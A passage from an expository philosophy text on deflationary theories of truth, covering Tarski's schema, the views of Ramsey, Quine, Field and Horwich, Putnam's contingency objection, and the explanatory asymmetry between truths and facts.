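Shamik Dasgupta, who asked what makes natural properties worth describing, has more recently raised the same kind of doubt about truth in *Undoing the Truth Fetish*. He denies that truth as such is what we should value in our beliefs, which leads him to pragmatism about what to value, whereas James redefined truth itself. The problem resembles the one about reference and reference*. We could pair beliefs with different conditions, so that the belief that this diamond is hard is paired with Mars's having two moons instead of the diamond's being hard, and call a belief "true*" if its new condition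 is met. We can then ask why we should want our beliefs to be true rather than true*.

For a toolmaker the answer is easy, because a drill with a soft stone in it won't work, no matter how many moons Mars has. But this makes truth valuable only as a means to success, as pragmatists have always said. It doesn't explain why anyone should want to know whether the dinosaur crossed the river, when nothing practical depends on it. Perhaps there is no further explanation, and some people are just curious about dinosaurs. They want to believe that the dinosaur crossed the river only if it did, regardless of how many moons Mars has. Dasgupta could reply that this describes what curious people want without showing that they ought to want it. He may be right, but the correspondence theory is about what truth is and doesn't imply that everyone should care about it.

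## "Snow is white": the deflationists' account of truth

Pragmatists and correspondence theorists disagree about what truth consists in. Deflationists think it doesn't consist in anything, and that there is hardly more to know about the truth of "snow is white" than this:

*"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.*

The words inside the quotation marks name a sentence, and the words at the end are about snow. We can write a similar statement for other sentences by filling in both gaps in a schema:

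*"p" is true if and only if p.*

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to imply every instance of this schema. Correspondence theorists accept the instances too, but they think a theory of truth should explain them, for example by saying that "snow" refers to snow and "is white" expresses a property that snow has. Deflationists think no deeper fact about truth explains them.

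The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates this with two truths. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of Venezuela's political history, and the Earth goes round the Sun because of the physics of the solar system. These explanations have nothing in common, so there seems to be no shared reason why both sentences are true. Mammals, by contrast, are all mammals because they descend from the same family of creatures. Being true is more like being a game, since chess and catch are both games but no single feature makes them both games.

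### What "true" is for

If calling "snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white, it may seem odd that we have the word. Deflationists answer that it lets us endorse claims we can't repeat. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, imagines that Oscar, whose judgment about food we trust, has just said something we didn't catch. We can still believe that what he said is true, and use this belief later:

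1. What Oscar said is true.
2. What Oscar said is that eels are good.
3. So the proposition that eels are good is true.
4. The proposition that eels are good is true if and only if eels are good.
5. So eels are good.

The word "true" also lets us generalise. From "the Moon is subject to gravity" we can get "every physical object is subject to gravity" by replacing a name. This doesn't work for "if snow is white, then snow is white", because we want to replace a whole sentence. We would have to say something like "for any p, if p then p", which isn't ordinary English, if we couldn't say that every sentence of the form "if p then p" is true. Similarly, a physicist who wants to believe that there are black holes only if there are, and so on for every other subject, can say they want to believe only what is true.

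### Ramsey, Quine, Field and Horwich

Frank Ramsey argued in 1927 that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means only that Caesar was murdered. He took "he is always right" to mean "for any p, if he asserts p, then p". English grammar makes it hard to leave out "is true" after the last "p", but Ramsey thought the words added nothing to what we say.

W. V. Quine doubted that there are propositions, so in 1970 he applied the idea to sentences. When we call "snow is white" true, he said, we call snow white. The word "true" cancels the quotation marks, which is why philosophers call his view disquotationalism. Sentences like "I am hungry" are a problem for this view because they are true when some people say them and false when others do. Quine therefore restricted his account to sentences that specify everything that might vary, such as "Albert Einstein is hungry at noon on 1 January 1947".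 Horwich doubts that there are enough such sentences, since most words have more than one possible interpretation and the same string of words can belong to several languages.

Hartry Field proposed a more flexible version in 1994. On his view, a speaker applies "true" to a sentence as that speaker understands it, and calling the sentence true adds nothing to what it already tells them. A speaker can understand "I am hungry" differently on different occasions, so Field doesn't need Quine's restriction. *Against Disquotation* argues that a standard deflationist strategy still fails for utterances whose truth depends on context.

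Paul Horwich applies the schema to propositions, and calls his view minimalism. He thinks the two sides of an instance are necessarily equivalent but, unlike Ramsey, he doesn't think they mean the same, since "the proposition that snow is white is true" contains the words "proposition" and "true" and "snow is white" doesn't. Horwich also accepts that truth is a property, because the argument about Oscar treats "is true" like any other predicate. But he denies that this property has an underlying nature to discover, as magnetism does. His theory of truth consists of all the instances, apart from some that lead to paradoxes. There is one for each proposition, including propositions that no existing language can express. Wilfrid Sellars compared such a theory to a telephone directory.

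### What deflationists deny

Deflationists can accept that snow is white and that "snow is white" is about snow. Their view is more modest than Rorty's, which rejects the idea that sentences represent the world. They can also say that a true statement "corresponds to the facts", if this is just a more elaborate way of calling it true.

Horwich goes further and accepts that truths correspond to reality, while denying that this is what truth is. He shows that a deflationist can derive something close to direct correspondence from trivial principles. Applied to snow, his derivation goes like this:

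1. "Snow" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is snow.
2. "Is white" applies to a thing if and only if that thing is white.
3. So "snow" refers to something that "is white" applies to if and only if snow is white.
4. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
5. So "snow is white" is true if and only if "snow" refers to something that "is white" applies to.

A correspondence theorist would use the last line to explain the fourth. Horwich takes the fourth line as basic and derives the last from it, together with equally trivial principles about reference. The two sides can therefore agree that "snow is white" matches reality, and disagree only about whether this match explains why the sentence is true.

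Some correspondence theorists, including Field in 1972, hoped to strengthen their explanation by showing that reference is a causal relation. Horwich points out that nobody has said exactly which causal relation it is, and thinks we should have expected this. His argument isn't conclusive, because it is hard to believe that people's past dealings with snow have nothing to do with why "snow" refers to it. But Horwich can accept that these dealings help give the word its meaning and still deny that they explain what truth is.

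A common objection is that truth must have a nature because it explains things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary wants to go to a party, believes it is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and gets there because her belief is true. Deflationists reply that we can explain her success without mentioning truth: she believed the party was at that address, and it was. "True beliefs help people get what they want" just summarises endlessly many explanations of this kind. Philip Kitcher objects that this overlooks systematic success, such as that of someone who keeps finding their way with a good map. A single fact, that the map's layout matches the town, explains the many true beliefs it gives its user. Correspondence does explain something here, but a deflationist can accept that, since a map shows that one place lies between two others by putting one mark between two others,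 whereas the words "snow is white" aren't arranged in any way that resembles white snow.

### If "snow is white" had meant that grass is red

English speakers could have used the words "snow is white" to say that grass is red. In that case the colour of snow would have had no bearing on whether they spoke truly. So the connection between these words and snow is contingent, but the disquotational schema seems to make it trivial. We can see the problem by comparing three possible worlds:

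| What people there mean by "snow is white" | Colours there | True, with our meaning? | True, with their meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That snow is white | Snow white, grass green | Yes | Yes |
| That grass is red | Snow white, grass green | Yes | No |
| That grass is red | Snow black, grass red | No | Yes |

If the schema holds at every world, it gives the answers in the third column. The last column instead shows whether the people at the second world speak truly when they utter the sentence.

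Putnam pressed this objection in 1985 against Tarski's method of defining truth for a particular language. Raatikainen (2008), in *Truth, Meaning, and Translation*, sets out the argument, which Arthur Pap had anticipated in 1954:

1. Given Tarski's definition, logic and facts about spelling are enough to prove that a sentence spelled S-N-O-W, space, I-S, space, W-H-I-T-E is true if and only if snow is white.
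2. Whatever we can prove in this way holds at every possible world.
3. So it holds at worlds where people use the sentence to say something else.
4. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on how people use it.
5. So Tarski has not defined truth.

Putnam concluded that a property a sentence would have however we used it "just isn't truth at all."

The usual reply is that Putnam has changed the language. Tarski defined truth only for languages whose words already have meanings. If people used "white" to mean green, they would be speaking a different language spelled like ours, and it would need its own definition of truth. Putnam later answered that we then have to say what distinguishes one language from another. He recalled that Rudolf Carnap had told him in the early 1950s to identify languages by their semantic rules, but he thought that nobody could state those rules without using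 the notion of truth.

Raatikainen responds that Tarski identified a language by how to translate it, and that a translation can pair expressions with expressions without mentioning the things they refer to. This may save Tarski's definition from circularity, but it doesn't remove the contingency, since "snow is white" is the correct translation of "Schnee ist weiss" because of how German speakers use those words.

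Field replies by applying "true" to sentences with the meanings they actually have. A string of letters needs more than white snow to be true, but given what we mean by "snow is white", it is far less clear that anything else is needed. We treated "3 > 2" the same way when we called it true at worlds where people use "3" for the number one. So the third column is correct for what it describes, and Field needs another way to describe the last column. He can say that the correct translation of what people say at the second world is "grass is red", which is false there.

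That answer works if we can explain what makes a translation correct without relying on the conditions under which sentences are true. Field himself has allowed that we may need more. McGee reports in *Two Conceptions of Truth?* that Field has suggested there are two useful conceptions of truth. On the disquotational conception, the instances of the schema are true by definition. On the correspondence conception, a sentence's truth conditions result from what speakers do with it. If we need the second conception to describe communities like the one at the second world, deflationism doesn't fully explain the truth of sentences.

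### Propositions instead of sentences

Horwich avoids the problem by starting with propositions. The words "snow is white" could have meant that grass is red, but the proposition *that snow is white* could not have been the proposition that grass is red. There is therefore nothing wrong with saying that, at every world, this proposition is true if and only if snow is white. We even need to say this to explain ordinary reasoning about possibilities. If what Smith said is possibly true, and Smith said that snow is white, it follows that snow could be white. Horwich then deals with utterances by means of a further principle:

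*If an utterance expresses the proposition that p, then it is true if and only if p.*

At the second world, people who say "snow is white" express the proposition that grass is red, so they speak truly only if grass is red. This gives the right answers in the last column. Which proposition the words express is contingent.

In 1994 Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith posed a dilemma for deflationists. If the schema is about sentences, it is false, because it ignores what the sentences mean. If it is about propositions, it is trivial, because the proposition that snow is white is by definition the one that is true just when snow is white. Deflationists can accept the second option, because a trivial theory is still true and they never promised a surprising one.

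But Horwich has to explain what it is for an utterance to express a proposition without using the notion of truth. Many philosophers think that we understand a sentence by knowing the conditions under which it would be true. If we used the schema to explain both "true" and what "snow is white" means, we would have, in Horwich's words, "a single equation and two unknowns". He therefore holds that words get their meanings from regularities in how people use them. This may be right, but it is a substantial theory of meaning. If "snow" turned out to get its meaning from a relation to snow, correspondence theorists could say that they had been describing that relation all along, though Horwich could answer that they had described meaning rather than truth.

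### Statements about all truths

The schema also generalises less well than one might expect. From the relevant instance and a little logic, we can prove that the proposition that if snow is white then snow is white is true, and likewise for any other single case. But Anil Gupta objected that we can't prove from the instances that *every* proposition of the form "if p then p" is true. A proof has finitely many premises, so it can use only finitely many instances. Adding more instances wouldn't help, because a list doesn't imply that it is complete. This is a problem for people who think the purpose of "true" is to generalise.

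A theory like logical atomism does better, because it includes the general rule that "if p then q" is true unless "p" is true and "q" isn't. Under this rule, a sentence of the form "if p then p" could be untrue only if "p" were both true and not true, so all such sentences are true. The schema gives us the rule for any particular pair of sentences, but not the general rule.

Horwich replies that anyone who is ready to accept that any given proposition has a certain feature may conclude that all propositions have it. He admits that this isn't a rule of logic but says it is reliable because of what propositions are like. The rule resembles the one with infinitely many premises that Read used to argue that every arithmetical truth has a proof. Field instead suggests reasoning directly with the schema, proving something with "p" left open and then generalising.

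Christopher Hill (2002) replaces the endless list with a single definition: a proposition is true if and only if, for some p, it is the proposition that p, and p. Horwich rejects definitions of this kind because he thinks we can explain "for some p" only by saying that some sentence put in place of "p" would be true. Hill tries to avoid this circularity by giving rules for reasoning with "for some p". I find this more promising than Horwich's reply, because people seem to understand "however she says things are, that's how they are" without first translating it into talk about truth. None of these solutions requires truth to be correspondence, and the problem mainly affects theories that consist only of instances.

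Stewart Shapiro thinks that even a general theory of truth would be a problem for deflationists. If we add plausible general principles about truth to the usual axioms of arithmetic, we can prove things about numbers that the axioms alone don't imply, including that the axioms are consistent. Shapiro asks how truth can be "thin" if we can use it to learn more about numbers. Field answers that we are still using "true" only to generalise. It lets us reason about all the sentences of arithmetic together, so it isn't surprising that we can prove more with it.

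### True because snow is white

The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white, but snow isn't white because the proposition is true. This asymmetry is one of the main reasons people find the correspondence theory attractive, and deflationists seem to have trouble with it. "If and only if" works equally well in both directions, so an instance of the schema doesn't tell us which side explains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that makes the trouble worse:

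1. The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white.
2. Necessarily, if snow is white then the proposition that snow is white is true, and vice versa.
3. So we can replace "the proposition that snow is white is true" in the first premise with "snow is white".
4. So snow is white because snow is white.

The conclusion is false, since nothing explains itself. The third step is doubtful even if the first two are correct. The set whose only member is Theaetetus exists at exactly the same worlds as Theaetetus. The set exists because he does, yet it would be absurd to infer that Theaetetus exists because Theaetetus exists. So we can't always replace a sentence before or after "because" with a necessarily equivalent one.

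Horwich can give this reply because he thinks the two sides of the schema differ in meaning, but it is harder for Ramsey to give. If "it is true that snow is white" means only that snow is white, then saying that it is true because snow is white seems to amount to the conclusion above. Ramsey could say that the first premise is just an emphatic way of denying that our opinions make snow white, but that would give up something most people believe.

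Horwich still has to explain why the explanation runs in only one direction. He says that we first explain why snow is white, from the laws of nature and the early state of the universe, and then use the schema to explain why the proposition is true. Physicists don't mention propositions when they explain the colour of snow, so the order isn't arbitrary. Crispin Wright and David Liggins have argued that this isn't enough to account for the asymmetry. Arithmetic shows why one might agree with them. The proposition that two plus two is four is true because two plus two is four, and not the reverse, but no law of nature explains why two plus two is four. Horwich could appeal to the basic principles of arithmetic instead, but nothing more basic explains those principles, and the direction seems just as clear for them.

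The asymmetry is weak evidence for correspondence, even if deflationists can't fully explain it. "There is no rhinoceros here" is true because there is no rhinoceros here, although nothing in the room matches the sentence. "It could have rained" is true because it could have rained, whether or not rain falls in some other universe. Horwich also notes that "true because snow is white" doesn't obviously imply "true because there is a fact that snow is white". The second phrase adds an object besides snow, namely the fact.

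### Necessary and contingent truths

Disquotation does not support the necessity thesis. On Field's reading, it is necessary that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This biconditional holds even at worlds where snow is black, but the sentence is false at those worlds, so its truth is contingent.

Deflationism also weakens an argument for the contingency thesis. One reason to think that contingent truths correspond to reality was that correspondence explains why their truth varies from world to world. But the schema already explains this. At a world where snow is black, snow isn't white, so the proposition that snow is white isn't true there. If we don't need correspondence to explain the variation, the lack of variation in arithmetic is no reason to think that arithmetical truths relate to reality differently.

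Deflationists therefore have no reason to accept either thesis. In the everyday sense, every truth corresponds to the facts, whether it is necessary or contingent. Whether a truth corresponds *directly* depends on what exists, which the schema doesn't determine. Field, for example, can accept that "two plus two is four" is true if and only if two plus two is four, but he denies both sides because he doesn't believe in numbers. A platonist deflationist would accept both.

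Deflationism makes it easier to hold that only some truths correspond directly. Pluralists had trouble with arguments that mix subjects, because the premises might be true in different ways. A deflationist can say that the premises and the conclusion are all true in the same thin sense, and that direct correspondence is a further feature that only some truths have. This approach also suits Thomasson, who calls claims about necessity true without looking for anything that makes them true.
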